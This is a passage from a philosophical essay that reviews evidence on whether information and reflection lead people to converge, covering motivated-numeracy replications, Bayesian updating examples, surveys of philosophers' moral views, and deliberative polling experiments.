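Larger studies have mostly had the same result. For *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021), Persson, Andersson and colleagues tested 3,000 people and published their analysis plan beforehand, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives a striking result. According to Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, Persson and colleagues found no general tendency for politics to matter more among numerate people. In *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022), Maguire, Persson and colleagues did not find even the basic bias. Their 1,114 American participants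 read tables about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, and Democrats and Republicans did about equally well whichever way the results pointed.

Kahan had argued that some failures to replicate might be due to small or unrepresentative samples. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, therefore recruited 2,355 people from a panel representative of the US population. One of the original researchers agreed that the panel was representative enough. Each participant read a table about gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability or taxes, with the same numbers that Kahan and colleagues had used.

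Participants were about 9 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the right answer suited their politics. The same increase in numeracy went with the same gain in accuracy, about 11 points, whether or not the answer suited their politics. On gun control, the pattern was if anything the reverse of the original one. The bias was 19 points among people with below-median numeracy and 2 points among the rest, though the difference was not statistically significant. Only taxation showed a pattern like the original, and that was not significant either.

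Stagnaro and colleagues covered five topics with only about 470 people on each, slightly fewer than the roughly 555 who read about guns in the original study, so their results for single topics are uncertain. But when they combined the topics, they had about four times as many people reading political tables as Kahan and colleagues did, and the estimated link between numeracy and bias was almost exactly zero.

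Stagnaro and colleagues also classified the earlier attempts by other teams, counting one success (the Australian study), six failures and three mixed results, including that of Persson and colleagues. This is a much less favourable record than the one Connor and colleagues give, partly because several of the failures are more recent, and perhaps also because researchers disagree about whether the basic bias is enough to count as a success.

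These failures are not evidence of convergence, though. On Stagnaro and colleagues' figures, a liberal is about 9 percentage points more likely than a conservative to correctly read a table showing that a gun ban reduced crime. More numerate people on both sides are more likely to read it correctly, but the gap between them is still about 9 points. The gap would have to close as both sides approached perfect accuracy, because people who always read tables correctly would always agree about what the tables show.

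### Making the evidence easier to read

Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) tested ways to reduce this bias in *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*. They gave British participants a table about whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns had increased support for Islamic extremism, and participants tended to give answers that fitted their ideology. The researchers then showed them the same table again with some help. In one experiment, with 974 participants, an explanation of how to calculate the proportions reduced the bias only slightly. In another, adding the percentages to the table reduced it substantially.

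The participants who were given percentages may have improved partly because they were looking at the table for a second time. But those who received the explanation also had a second look, and they improved little. The percentages more likely helped because they left almost nothing to work out. People often accept an unwelcome result if it is easy to see, and an ideal judge would easily see the result in any table.

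Yu and Opfer tested a different kind of help, drawing the numbers as coloured segments of a line so that people could compare the proportions by eye. This raised accuracy from 43 to 56 per cent, but it helped as much with the skin cream as with gun control, so it did not specifically reduce political bias.

Gustafsson and colleagues conclude from earlier work that numeracy helps people solve these problems but may not affect their bias. That seems a fair summary of the evidence, although results vary between studies. In an experiment on climate change, *Motivated reasoning about climate change and the influence of Numeracy*, more numerate participants were better at distinguishing the results of two imaginary studies, but it was unclear whether they were also less inclined to favour their own side. Some theorists still start from Kahan's original finding. *A Theory of Appropriateness That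 Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) describes a model in which group loyalty steers a person's chain of thought from its first step, and numeracy makes the conclusion easier to justify. This might happen in some people, but after the large replications there is little evidence that it makes numerate groups more divided in general.

### Prior beliefs without bias

Even the basic bias may have nothing to do with loyalty. Suppose someone has read twenty good studies showing that gun bans reduce crime, and then sees a table that seems to show the opposite. She would be right to suspect a mistake and recheck the numbers. She would have less reason to recheck a table that seemed to confirm the studies. She would therefore make more errors when the correct answer was unexpected, even if she belonged to no political group and did not care what the answer was.

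She might also misunderstand the task and say what she believed about gun bans after taking the table into account, rather than what the table showed. Her answer would then be wrong in the experiment even though it was a reasonable view of gun bans.

Liberals and conservatives tend to have different beliefs about gun bans before an experiment begins, so an experiment that compares them also compares people with different prior beliefs. Glüer-Pagin and Spectre point out that this problem affects research on motivated reasoning in general. Stagnaro and colleagues mention that a version of this problem could explain Kahan's original result, because people who are better at reasoning may rely more on their prior beliefs about a topic, and so appear more partisan without being more loyal to a party.

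To test this, researchers have to ask people what they believe before showing them the table. When Stagnaro and colleagues took prior beliefs into account, people were 6 points more likely to be right if the correct answer matched their belief. The effect of politics fell only from about 9 points to 8. Neither effect grew with numeracy. Prior beliefs therefore explain some of the errors, but apparently not most of the political bias. (A short survey question measures beliefs only roughly, so it is possible that some of the remaining 8 points is also due to prior beliefs.)

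Yu and Opfer's results favour the prior-belief account more strongly. Among their 1,000 participants, numeracy did not increase the effect of party and ideology. But when they grouped people by their prior opinions on the topic, the advantage of having an answer that matched one's opinion grew with numeracy. The same was true for the skin cream, a topic on which people had no group position to defend.

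This finding needs caution because Yu and Opfer had not planned the analysis in advance. It is also odd that participants did better on the skin cream question when the table contradicted their opinion (61 per cent right) than when it supported it (37 per cent), since a simple preference for one's own opinion would produce the reverse. On gun control, they were right about half the time in both cases. Yu and Opfer's experiment is not enough to establish that numerate people rely more on their prior beliefs, though they may well do so.

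### Two ways to read the same evidence

Disagreement is a much less serious problem for uniqueness if people began with different beliefs than if they read evidence differently.

Bayes' theorem gives a rule for changing a belief in response to evidence. It is simplest to state in terms of odds. If Nora is 90 per cent sure that a gun ban reduces crime, her odds are 9 to 1. Each new piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence would be if the ban did reduce crime than if it didn't. The rule is

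new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose Nora gives a claim a probability of 0.9 and Felix gives it 0.1, so their odds are 9 to 1 and 1 to 9. They then read ten independent studies, and both give each study a likelihood ratio of 2. Each study doubles their odds, so all ten multiply them by 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Nora's odds become 9,216 to 1 and Felix's about 114 to 1.

| Studies read | Nora's probability | Felix's probability | Gap |
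|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Both end up above 0.99. Felix needed more evidence than Nora, but neither was biased, and a researcher who stopped after three studies would still find them far apart. The gap can even widen for a while. If two people start at 0.30 and 0.01, one study with a likelihood ratio of 2 takes them to about 0.46 and 0.02, and the gap grows from 29 points to 44. After ten such studies, they are at about 0.998 and 0.91. So even when a group becomes more divided as it learns, it may be on its way to agreement. (This works only if nobody starts at exactly 0 or 1, because no amount of evidence can move a person who is completely certain.)

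Now suppose Nora and Felix both start at 0.5, and the evidence is a series of announcements by city governments that their bans have worked. Nora thinks governments mostly tell the truth, so she gives each announcement a likelihood ratio of 2. Felix thinks they boast most about policies that are failing, so he gives each one a ratio of ½. After three announcements, Nora's odds are 8 to 1 and Felix's are 1 to 8, so their probabilities are about 0.89 and 0.11. After ten, their probabilities are about 0.999 and 0.001. Each announcement moves them further apart, even though both receive the same information.

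Felix is updating correctly, given what he believes about governments. He is engaged in what Kahan calls motivated reasoning if he holds that belief only because his friends would disapprove of him for trusting a government, but not if he formed it after years of reporting on city politics. The numbers are the same in both cases, which helps to explain why experimenters find it so hard to tell bias from honest disagreement.

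For factual questions, a defender of uniqueness has a good reply. Researchers could find out whether governments boast about failing policies by looking up what happened to crime after past announcements. Ideal judges would have that information, so they would give each announcement the same likelihood ratio. When people disagree about gun crime because they trust different sources, their disagreement gives us little reason to think that ideal judges would disagree.

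### From facts to moral judgments

All the experiments with tables test whether people can draw the right conclusion from numbers, even when the topic is as plainly moral as same-sex marriage. None of them tests moral judgment. A participant could see that a gun ban reduced crime and still think the ban wrong, because they believe people have a right to carry a weapon for self-defence. Kahan and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to make value judgments about what to do once they have established the facts.

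Drummond and Fischhoff's findings on stem cells come closest to a direct test. Stem cell research raises a moral question because scientists destroy human embryos to obtain some of the cells. People with more education and scientific knowledge were more divided about it along political and religious lines, which suggests that learning more science does not settle the question. But someone's opinion of stem cell research may depend on how likely they think it is to produce cures, as well as on what they think an embryo is. The survey does not show which of these divided the educated people. (McAuliffe and McCullough's evidence on intelligence does not help here, because it does not measure agreement.)

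The experiments with tables are still relevant to moral reasoning. If people favour welcome conclusions about a table with one correct answer, they probably do so at least as much when they weigh moral arguments, where no calculation can prove them wrong. Greater numeracy did not reduce this bias in most of the studies, so there is little reason to expect cleverness alone to reduce it in ethics. There is weaker support for the claim that cleverness makes moral disagreements worse. The main evidence for a similar claim about facts came from Kahan's original experiment, and most later researchers have not been able to replicate its result.

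The example of Nora and Felix is harder to dismiss when the question is moral. Suppose Marta and Paul start out equally unsure whether the law should allow euthanasia, then spend a month in the same hospice. They meet ten dying patients, some of whom ask a doctor to end their lives. Each time, Marta is struck by how clearly the patient has thought about it, and becomes more confident that the law should allow it. Both she and Paul feel a strong reluctance to let anyone end a patient's life, but Paul takes this as a sign that doing so would be wrong, while Marta puts it down to squeamishness.

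They agree about everything that happened in the hospice, yet they disagree more after each patient. Felix could check his opinion of city governments against the crime figures, but Paul has no list of correct moral answers to show him how often his reluctance has been right. A realist can still say that his reluctance deserves a certain weight, which an ideal judge would know. But if knowing the correct weight is itself moral knowledge, the definition of an ideal judge does not supply it, and two judges with all the non-moral facts could keep interpreting the same month in opposite ways.

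## What people who study ethics for a living agree on

Unlike the numeracy experiments, surveys of philosophers measure moral judgments directly, and many respondents have spent years studying moral arguments. If more information and reflection make moral judgments converge, these respondents should agree with one another more than other people do.

### The 2020 PhilPapers survey

The philosophers David Bourget and David Chalmers asked 100 questions from across philosophy in *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*. They invited the regular faculty of philosophy departments in six English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English, 7,685 people in all. Of these, 1,785 (23 per cent) completed the survey. Everyone received 40 main questions. Each of the other 60, which included questions on abortion and capital punishment, went to a random sixth of participants, although anyone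 could volunteer to answer more. Participants could accept an answer or lean towards it, endorse several answers, or write in their own.

One question was about normative theories, which are general accounts of what makes acts right. Consequentialists hold that the right act is the one with the best results. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results. Virtue ethicists start from what a person of good character would do. The table counts everyone who accepted or leaned towards each answer.

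| Question | Answers (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Normative theory | virtue ethics 37, deontology 32, consequentialism 31, other 18 |
| Moral realism | for 62, against 26, other 12 |
| Trolley problem, switch version | divert 63, don't divert 13, other 23 |
| Trolley problem, push version | push 22, don't push 56, other 22 |
| Abortion in the first trimester | permissible 82, impermissible 13, other 5 |
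| Eating animals | meat permissible 48, only products such as milk and eggs 26, neither 18, other 10 |
| Capital punishment | permissible 18, impermissible 75, other 7 |

Philosophers were most united about abortion and capital punishment. No normative theory attracted even two in five of them, although they could choose more than one. (About 15 per cent did, which is why those figures add up to more than 100.)

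The majority for moral realism does not necessarily support uniqueness. When Bourget and Chalmers asked whether two people with the same evidence can rationally disagree, 70 per cent said yes and 19 per cent said no. The question was not specifically about ethics, but someone who gives both majority answers can believe that there is a moral truth and that a perfectly rational person might miss it.

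### Specialists, and what changed after 2009

Bourget and Chalmers also compared specialists in each area with other philosophers, leaving out anyone who answered "other". The specialists in the first three rows of the next table work on normative ethics, and those in the last two rows work on applied ethics. The last two columns give the chance that two people picked at random from the same group would disagree, which is 2p(1 − p) when a share p of the group accepts an answer.

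| Answer | Specialists who accept it | Others who accept it | Two specialists disagree | Two others disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | 88% | 82% | 21% | 29% |
| Push the man | 24% | 29% | 37% | 42% |
| Deontology | 49% | 37% | 50% | 47% |
| Human genetic engineering is permissible | 83% | 76% | 28% | 37% |
| Eating meat is permissible | 41% | 55% | 48% | 49% |

Specialists agree with one another slightly more than other philosophers do about the trolley problem and genetic engineering. Most applied ethicists who take a position on eating meat think it is wrong, while most other philosophers think it is permissible, but applied ethicists are about as divided on this as the others. Bourget and Chalmers found no significant difference between specialists and other philosophers on moral realism, abortion or capital punishment.

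Thirty of the questions had also appeared in a 2009 survey, so Bourget and Chalmers could check whether disagreement had narrowed over eleven years. They compared about a hundred departments from each year. The share of philosophers who favoured moral realism rose from 56 to 60 per cent. Deontology fell from 25.9 to 22.5 per cent and consequentialism from 23.6 to 21.3, while virtue ethics stayed at 18.2. These figures count only people who chose a single theory, and the 2020 form made it easier to choose several, so the small declines may not be real.

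Philosophers agreed slightly less about the switch case in 2020 than in 2009. Of those who took a side, 90 per cent would have diverted the trolley in 2009 and 85 per cent in 2020. Among people who answered both surveys, the figure fell from 92 to 86 per cent. This may be only an order effect, because the push case was new in 2020. Among philosophers who would not push and who took a side on the switch case, 84 per cent of those who saw the switch case first would divert the trolley, compared with 67 per cent of those who saw the push case first.

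Philosophers' answers to the moral questions that Bourget and Chalmers asked twice barely converged over a decade of professional argument. This is the net change, so individual philosophers may have changed their minds in opposite directions. There are no earlier figures for abortion, eating meat or capital punishment. Opinion about meat may well be changing, since support for veganism correlated more strongly with year of birth than any other answer did (0.27, with younger philosophers more in favour). But the cause may be older philosophers retiring rather than argument changing minds.

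### Agreement about cases

The philosopher Mark Boespflug set out to show that ethicists agree more than they are reputed to. He published his results in the journal *Episteme* and as charts on a web page, *ethics data*. For the first of two studies, he recruited participants through two blogs that philosophers read and kept the answers of 364 people with a graduate degree in philosophy. About nine in ten claimed some area of ethics as a speciality or competence. He asked about roughly a hundred issues and usually reported the split among those who took a side.

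Boespflug's participants split almost evenly on normative theory and fairly evenly on what justifies punishment, whether zoos should keep animals, and whether universities and employers may give preference by race or gender. But on most practical questions, one side had a clear majority. About 85 per cent wanted capital punishment to be illegal. Large majorities condemned eating factory-farmed meat, supported stricter gun laws and thought people were obliged to get vaccinated against Covid-19.

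The answers about abortion are the most informative, because Boespflug asked the same people about each stage of pregnancy. Of those who took a side, 91 per cent wanted abortion to be legal in the first trimester, 82.5 per cent in the second and 51 per cent in the third. If each ethicist would allow abortion up to some stage and forbid it afterwards, about 9 per cent would forbid it from the start, 8 or 9 per cent would allow it only in the first trimester, 31 or 32 per cent only in the first two, and the rest in all three. These people disagree considerably about where to draw the line, but nine in ten agree about the first trimester because they would all draw it later. People who give different weights to years of life can likewise agree about one pair of patients and disagree about another.

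Blog readers who volunteer for a survey may be unusual, so for his second study Boespflug invited 136 ethicists from a random selection of American universities and colleges. Only 48 took part, but the main results were similar. All of them condemned chattel slavery, killing people for their religious beliefs and making children do dangerous work. Over 97 per cent condemned foot binding and the use of torture as punishment. (A unanimous sample of 48 is still compatible with dissent by as much as 6 per cent of the profession.)

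Bioethicists, who study moral questions in medicine and research, come closest to specializing in the administrator's problem. *Bioethicists Today* (Pierson, Gibert and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 824 bioethicists in the United States, 48 per cent of those contacted. According to the team's post *Survey: bioethicists' views on bioethical issues*, 87 per cent thought abortion was permissible, and 82 per cent thought it was permissible to select embryos on at least some grounds. Bioethicists were more divided about medical aid in dying and paying blood donors, according to a summary from Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania.

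Boespflug found somewhat more agreement on medical aid in dying, which is close to the question that divides Marta and Paul. Among participants who specialized in the subject and took a side, 78 per cent thought it permissible for a doctor to help a patient die. The figure for all participants was slightly higher, so people who knew more about the issue agreed, if anything, less.

### How people can agree without a shared theory

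Ethicists who disagree about what makes acts right still agree about many particular acts. One explanation is that they have changed their theories to fit the cases. *Looking Back and Ahead*, the closing chapter of a book about rival moral theories that give the same verdicts, traces how this may have happened. Jeremy Bentham's utilitarianism counted only the amount of pleasure. John Stuart Mill brought the theory closer to common opinion by distinguishing between kinds of pleasure, and G. E. Moore brought it closer still by adding other things that are good in themselves.

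Some consequentialists can now match the verdicts of almost any rival theory by changing how they rank outcomes. Suppose a magistrate could prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. A deontologist says he must not do it. A consequentialist can agree by ranking the framing as a worse outcome than the deaths in the riot. The deontologist may add that the magistrate must not frame one man even to stop a colleague from framing two. The consequentialist can agree again by saying that the ranking depends on who is acting, and that each magistrate should rank as worst the outcome in which he himself frames somebody. The two then agree about both cases but still give different reasons.

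Deontologists have also revised their theories. W. D. Ross could not accept that people should keep a promise no matter how terrible the consequences, so he held that other duties can outweigh the duty to keep promises. The search for reflective equilibrium would encourage such changes, because it requires theorists to give weight to the judgments they already hold. *Looking Back and Ahead* presents these explanations as little more than guesses, but they fit the survey results well.

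Ethicists may also do without moral theories much of the time. In DeGrazia's experience, the most powerful ethical arguments rarely appeal to a theory (*Leveraging a Sturdy Norm*, 2023). For example, someone can argue against factory farming from the premise that it is wrong to cause severe suffering for a small benefit. Most people accept that premise, whichever theory they favour.

How much this agreement counts as evidence depends on which of these explanations is right. Boespflug suggests that if ethicists reach the same verdict from different theories, their opinions are fairly independent of one another. That would be true if each of them had chosen a theory first and then worked out what it implied. But if they adjusted their theories until the theories gave the accepted verdicts, the match adds little, because it would have occurred whether or not those verdicts were correct. Kappel,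 Andersen and colleagues (2026) conclude in *On the Epistemic Significance of Convergence in Ethical Theory* that it is harder than most people would think to explain why agreement among the major theories should make anyone more confident in the theories' practical advice.

Still, experts who disagree about theory also tend to disagree about hard cases. Pierson and colleagues found that bioethicists' normative commitments predict their views on particular issues. In the PhilPapers survey, philosophers who favoured consequentialism were considerably more willing to push the man in front of the trolley (a correlation of 0.42). People may choose a theory because of their judgments about such cases, or judge the cases by their theory.

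### Why an oracle may need the theory

An oracle could answer many familiar questions by reporting the verdicts that ethicists share, but ethicists have no shared verdict on a question that nobody has considered.

Suppose two doctors, Lena and Omar, agree about every case they have met. Both would rather cure a thousand headaches than one, and neither would let a patient die to cure a thousand headaches. Lena adds up harms and thinks it would take ten million headaches to outweigh one death. Omar thinks no number of headaches could outweigh a death. No hospital has to choose between one life and ten million headaches, so the two doctors never find out that they disagree. Then a government asks an oracle whether to add a substance to the water supply that would spare each of sixty million people one headache and kill one person at random. Lena's principle implies that the government should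 add it, while Omar's implies that it shouldn't.

Both principles fit all the hospital cases but can diverge beyond them, so those cases cannot settle which is right. DeGrazia's sturdy norms don't obviously help either. Lena and Omar both accept that we should relieve pain and that we should not kill, but they need to know which matters more at this scale.

Philosophers are already working on some unfamiliar questions. The Institute for Futures Studies in Sweden describes a project on whether the major ethical theories are secretly becoming more alike. According to the institute, questions about future generations and about coordination between many people gravely challenge all of the traditions and have led to significant changes in them. Theorists who revise their views in response to the same problems may end up closer together. So far, however, ethicists agree least about theory, which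 an oracle would need most when the question is new.

### How far to trust the figures

Most people invited to these surveys did not respond. Bourget and Chalmers adjusted their results for differences in gender and speciality between respondents and the profession, and few figures moved by more than 3 percentage points. They could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a dislike of multiple-choice questions about philosophy.

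But the largest majorities would remain even if the philosophers who answered differed considerably from those who didn't. About 1,100 philosophers, roughly 15 per cent of those invited, answered the question about abortion, and 82 per cent of them thought abortion permissible. Opinion among everyone invited would be evenly split only if about 45 per cent of the others thought so, and a difference that large seems unlikely. The majority for moral realism is less secure. Of those who answered, 62 per cent were realists, and the majority would disappear if 47 per cent of the others were.

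### Whether the agreement comes from studying ethics

Ethicists seem to agree more than the public, at least on some issues. An overwhelming majority of the ethicists in Boespflug's study wanted stricter gun laws, compared with 53 per cent of Americans in a 2021 poll he cites. We would expect this if information and reflection make moral judgments converge, but ethicists could also agree because of who enters the field.

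Philosophy of religion shows how strongly self-selection might affect what specialists believe. In the PhilPapers survey, 78 per cent of specialists in the subject who took a side believed in God, compared with 17 per cent of other philosophers. It seems more likely that religious people are more interested in the subject than that studying the arguments for God's existence closely persuades people. Bourget and Chalmers point out that their data do not show which way the influence runs.

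Schwitzgebel and Rust (2011), in *The Self-Reported Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, compared ethicists with other philosophers and professors in other departments, and found that ethicists held somewhat stricter views on some issues. In a survey that Bourget and Chalmers cite, 60 per cent of ethicists rated eating meat as morally bad, compared with 45 per cent of other philosophers. The arguments about animals may have convinced the ethicists, or people who worry about animals may be more likely to take up ethics. Philosophers tend to favour the first kind of explanation. *An Empirical Perspective on Moral Expertise*, a study of 4,087 philosophers in 96 countries, reports that the vast majority believe in moral expertise and think that philosophical training helps people acquire it.

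Comparing ethicists with other philosophers suggests that studying ethics is not the main reason ethicists agree about abortion and capital punishment. If it were, they should be noticeably more united than people who work on logic or the philosophy of language, but Bourget and Chalmers found no significant difference. They could have missed a moderate difference, and most philosophers have studied some ethics. Still, whatever produced these majorities seems to have affected the whole profession.

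Shared politics is an obvious possible explanation for agreement among ethicists. About ten times as many of Boespflug's participants were liberal as conservative. The philosopher Adam Elga has pointed out that if the members of a group always think alike, hearing from a second member tells us nothing we had not learned from the first. If ethicists agree because they share the same politics, a large majority of them would be weak evidence of what people conclude when they reflect separately.

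Boespflug finds it suspicious that critics accuse ethicists of groupthink as soon as someone finds agreement among them, since philosophers usually describe ethics as a field where nobody agrees. He also asks why groupthink would not have produced agreement about normative theory. The reason may be that political movements take positions on abortion and guns but not on virtue ethics, so shared politics would lead ethicists to agree on practical issues but not on theory, as he found.

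His most important reply is that conservative ethicists often do not give conservative answers. In the first study, 55 per cent of them wanted stricter gun laws, 55 per cent thought governments were justified in allowing same-sex marriage, and 47 per cent wanted capital punishment to be illegal. He concludes that on most controversial issues, knowing that an ethicist is conservative does not help much in predicting their view.

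This conclusion does not follow from the figures, because to know whether politics predicts an answer, we have to compare conservatives with everyone else. Only 11 per cent of conservatives wanted abortion to be legal in the first trimester, compared with 91 per cent of all participants. That is a gap of 80 percentage points. (The second study is no help here. The percentages for conservatives are nearly all multiples of 25, which suggests that there were only about four of them.)

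A rough calculation, which ignores moderates and assumes exactly ten liberals for every conservative, shows how much the result could depend on the political balance. For the overall figure on first-trimester abortion to be 91 per cent, about 99 per cent of liberals must have wanted it to be legal. With equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, the overall figure would be 55 per cent. The same calculation lowers the share against capital punishment from 85 to 68 per cent. So the majority against capital punishment is fairly robust, while the near-consensus on abortion could mostly result from who becomes an ethicist.

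Bioethics may have a similar weakness, which an ideal judge would not have. Pierson and colleagues found that the field is less diverse than the American population and even than other academic disciplines. Pierson, whom Kusterbeck quotes, thinks such a field lacks the range of experiences and viewpoints it needs to deal with complex ethical issues.

However, the agreement may not be merely a product of shared politics. People may call themselves liberal partly because they support legal abortion, which would help explain why the two go together. And if studying ethics turned conservatives into liberals, the shortage of conservatives among ethicists would itself be a sign of convergence.

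In the PhilPapers survey, belief in God correlated at −0.65 with the view that abortion is permissible, one of the strongest links between any two answers. Realists could therefore argue, as they do about religious objections to euthanasia, that ideal judges would settle most of the remaining dispute about abortion. That is a reasonable defusing explanation, although people may also adopt or abandon a religion because of its moral teaching.

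Surveys of ethicists cannot show whether studying ethics brought their views closer together or whether their views were already similar before they began. To find out, researchers would have to record students' moral views before their first ethics class, follow both those who became ethicists and those who did not, and see whose opinions moved closer together.

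## What happens when people are given information and time to deliberate

People who choose to study ethics may differ from those who don't, so some experimenters instead give ordinary people information, arguments or time to think, and ask for their opinions before and after. Most of these experiments concern policy questions, such as whether to raise the minimum wage. If two sides move closer on such a question, they may have learned the same facts without their values becoming any more similar. Experiments on plainly moral questions are rarer and usually smaller.

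### A weekend in Dallas

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the deliberative poll to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and information to consider it properly. Organizers first survey a random sample of the population. They then give the participants briefing materials that people with opposing views have checked for balance, and bring everyone together, usually for a long weekend. Participants talk in randomly assigned small groups. Moderators raise arguments on both sides without revealing their own opinions, and each group agrees on questions for a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Nobody votes, and no group has to reach a decision. At the end, participants privately fill in the same questionnaire as before. Where possible, a control group that stays at home also fills it in twice.

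Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021), in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?*, describe a poll called America in One Room. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for four days, while another 844 people served as a control group. Both groups rated 47 policy proposals from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The parties began far apart on 26 of the proposals. On each of these, at least 15 per cent of Democrats chose one end of the scale and at least 15 per cent of Republicans chose the other, and most people in each party who took a side took the same side as those at their party's extreme.

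By Sunday, the average Democrat and the average Republican had moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals. The control group hardly changed. Fishkin and colleagues count 20 of the changes as significant compared with the control group, including one where the gap shrank only slightly but both parties ended up in favour. The table gives average ratings before and after the weekend for five of the proposals.

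| Proposal | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership (a trade agreement) | 7.16 → 8.56 | 4.24 → 6.15 | 2.92 → 2.41 |
| Tax capital gains like wages | 6.35 → 6.49 | 4.61 → 4.58 | 1.74 → 1.91 |

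Republicans moved a long way towards the Democrats on immigration, Democrats turned against some of their own party's expensive proposals, and both parties became more enthusiastic about the trade agreement, so participants were not simply moving to a midpoint between the parties. Across all 26 proposals, the average gap fell from about 3.9 points to 3.0, which left roughly three-quarters of the disagreement in place.

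On all 26 proposals, the participants in Dallas who had started at 0 or 10 became less extreme, and they moved significantly more than people in the control group who had also started at the ends of the scale. The comparison with the control group is needed because someone at the end of a scale can move in only one direction.

Some of these changes seem to have come from learning facts. Democrats worried about what their party's proposals would add to the national debt, and about whether a $15 minimum wage made sense in every part of the country. The change on immigration is harder to classify. Many participants had relatives or acquaintances who were in the country illegally, and these people's situations came up in the discussions. Republicans may have learned new facts about these people's lives or come to care more about facts they already knew, and the questionnaires cannot show which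 happened. Either change might bring someone closer to the view of Firth's ideal observer, who vividly pictures what each affected person goes through.

Deliberation also made Democrats and Republicans like each other more. On a scale from 0 to 100, each party's feelings towards the other rose from about 20 to about 33 or 35. This complicates the evidence, since people sometimes adopt an opinion because they like the person who holds it.

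### Ten months later

In July 2020, the researchers asked the participants and the control group about the 26 proposals again. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) combined each person's answers into a single score from most liberal to most conservative. The participants' scores had moved much of the way back to where they started. Some differences from the first survey remained, but they largely disappeared when the researchers compared participants with the control group.

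The weekend seemed to have a lasting effect on voting. In October 2020, Joe Biden led Donald Trump by 28 percentage points among participants and by 4 points in the control group. Participants were also following the campaign more closely and knew more about politics. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference in voting to this greater engagement. But people can prefer the same candidate for many reasons, so the result does not show that participants had come to agree about refugees or health care.

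Fishkin and his coauthors do not think the reversion undermines deliberative polls, whose purpose is to record what people think while the arguments are fresh in their minds. That is reasonable if the participants later forgot what they had learned, since an ideal judge would forget nothing. But if they remembered the arguments and found them less convincing at home, their opinions in Dallas may have depended on the people they were with. On these policy questions, the effects of deliberation mostly did not last, as defenders of convergence had expected them to.

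### When everyone in the room already agrees

Discussion can also drive people apart. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes a study in which 63 people in Colorado met in small groups to discuss affirmative action, global warming and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants in Boulder, a mostly liberal city, became more liberal on all three issues, and those in Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one, became more conservative. Members of each group came to agree more with one another, while the two cities moved further apart. Social psychologists call this group polarization, the tendency of like-minded people to hold a more extreme version of their initial view after discussing it.

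The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives two reasons why discussion makes like-minded groups more extreme. Most of the arguments that come up support the view members already hold, so they hear new reasons for it and few against it. People also compare themselves with the rest of the group and adjust their opinions to fit in. Fishkin's design counters both effects. The briefing materials and moderators supply arguments for each side, random assignment puts supporters of different parties in the same group, and nobody has to reveal a final opinion. The Colorado groups had no balanced briefing and tried to reach a common decision.

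The two experiments differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which feature matters most. In Finland, Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) varied the rules while keeping the groups like-minded. They found, in *Samtal om svenskan* (Conversations about Swedish), that discussion rules and a moderator counteracted polarization. A procedure that makes people consider the other side may therefore matter more than having people with different views in the group.

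Group polarization is only weak evidence against uniqueness, because an ideal judge would have heard every argument and would feel no pressure to fit in. But it does show that agreement within a group is poor evidence of agreement between groups. Someone who saw only the Boulder discussions might have concluded that deliberation produces consensus.

### Agreeing on what the dispute is about

Deliberation may also change the form of a disagreement without reducing it. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) give the example of a community choosing between coal, natural gas and wind power. At the time, coal was cheap but dirty, gas was cleaner but cost more, and wind was the cleanest and most expensive. If people see the choice as a trade-off between cost and cleanliness, they will line up the options from coal to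 gas to wind. Each person then has a favourite, and likes the other options less the further they are from it in either direction.

Preferences of this kind are single-peaked. Someone whose favourite is coal or wind must rank gas second, and someone whose favourite is gas may rank the other two in either order. This excludes only the two rankings that put gas last.

A group whose preferences are not single-peaked may have no majority view at all. Suppose three people rank the options as follows.

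| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | coal | gas | wind |
| Ben | gas | wind | coal |
| Cleo | wind | coal | gas |

Ada and Cleo prefer coal to gas, Ada and Ben prefer gas to wind, and Ben and Cleo prefer wind to coal. Whichever option the group picks, a majority would prefer another. Only Cleo ranks gas last. If she came to see the choice as the others do and ranked gas above coal, a majority would prefer gas to coal and to wind, though all three people would still have different favourites.

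List and colleagues tested whether deliberation makes preferences more single-peaked, using rankings from nine deliberative polls on thirteen issues, including electricity supply in Texas, the future of the British monarchy and an airport in Connecticut. For each issue, they found the ordering of options under which the largest share of participants had single-peaked preferences. After deliberation, that share rose by an average of 10 percentage points. It rose by 14 points on issues that had received little public attention but did not rise on the three most familiar ones, perhaps because people had already discussed them. The increase averaged 15 points among participants who knew more at the end and 5 points among those who knew less, which suggests that learning contributed to it.

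They separately measured agreement on the answer as the chance that two people picked at random have the same favourite option (allowing for picking the same person twice). This chance rose on only four of the thirteen issues, and on average it fell by about 5 percentage points. Participants often came to agree on what they were arguing about without coming to agree on the answer.

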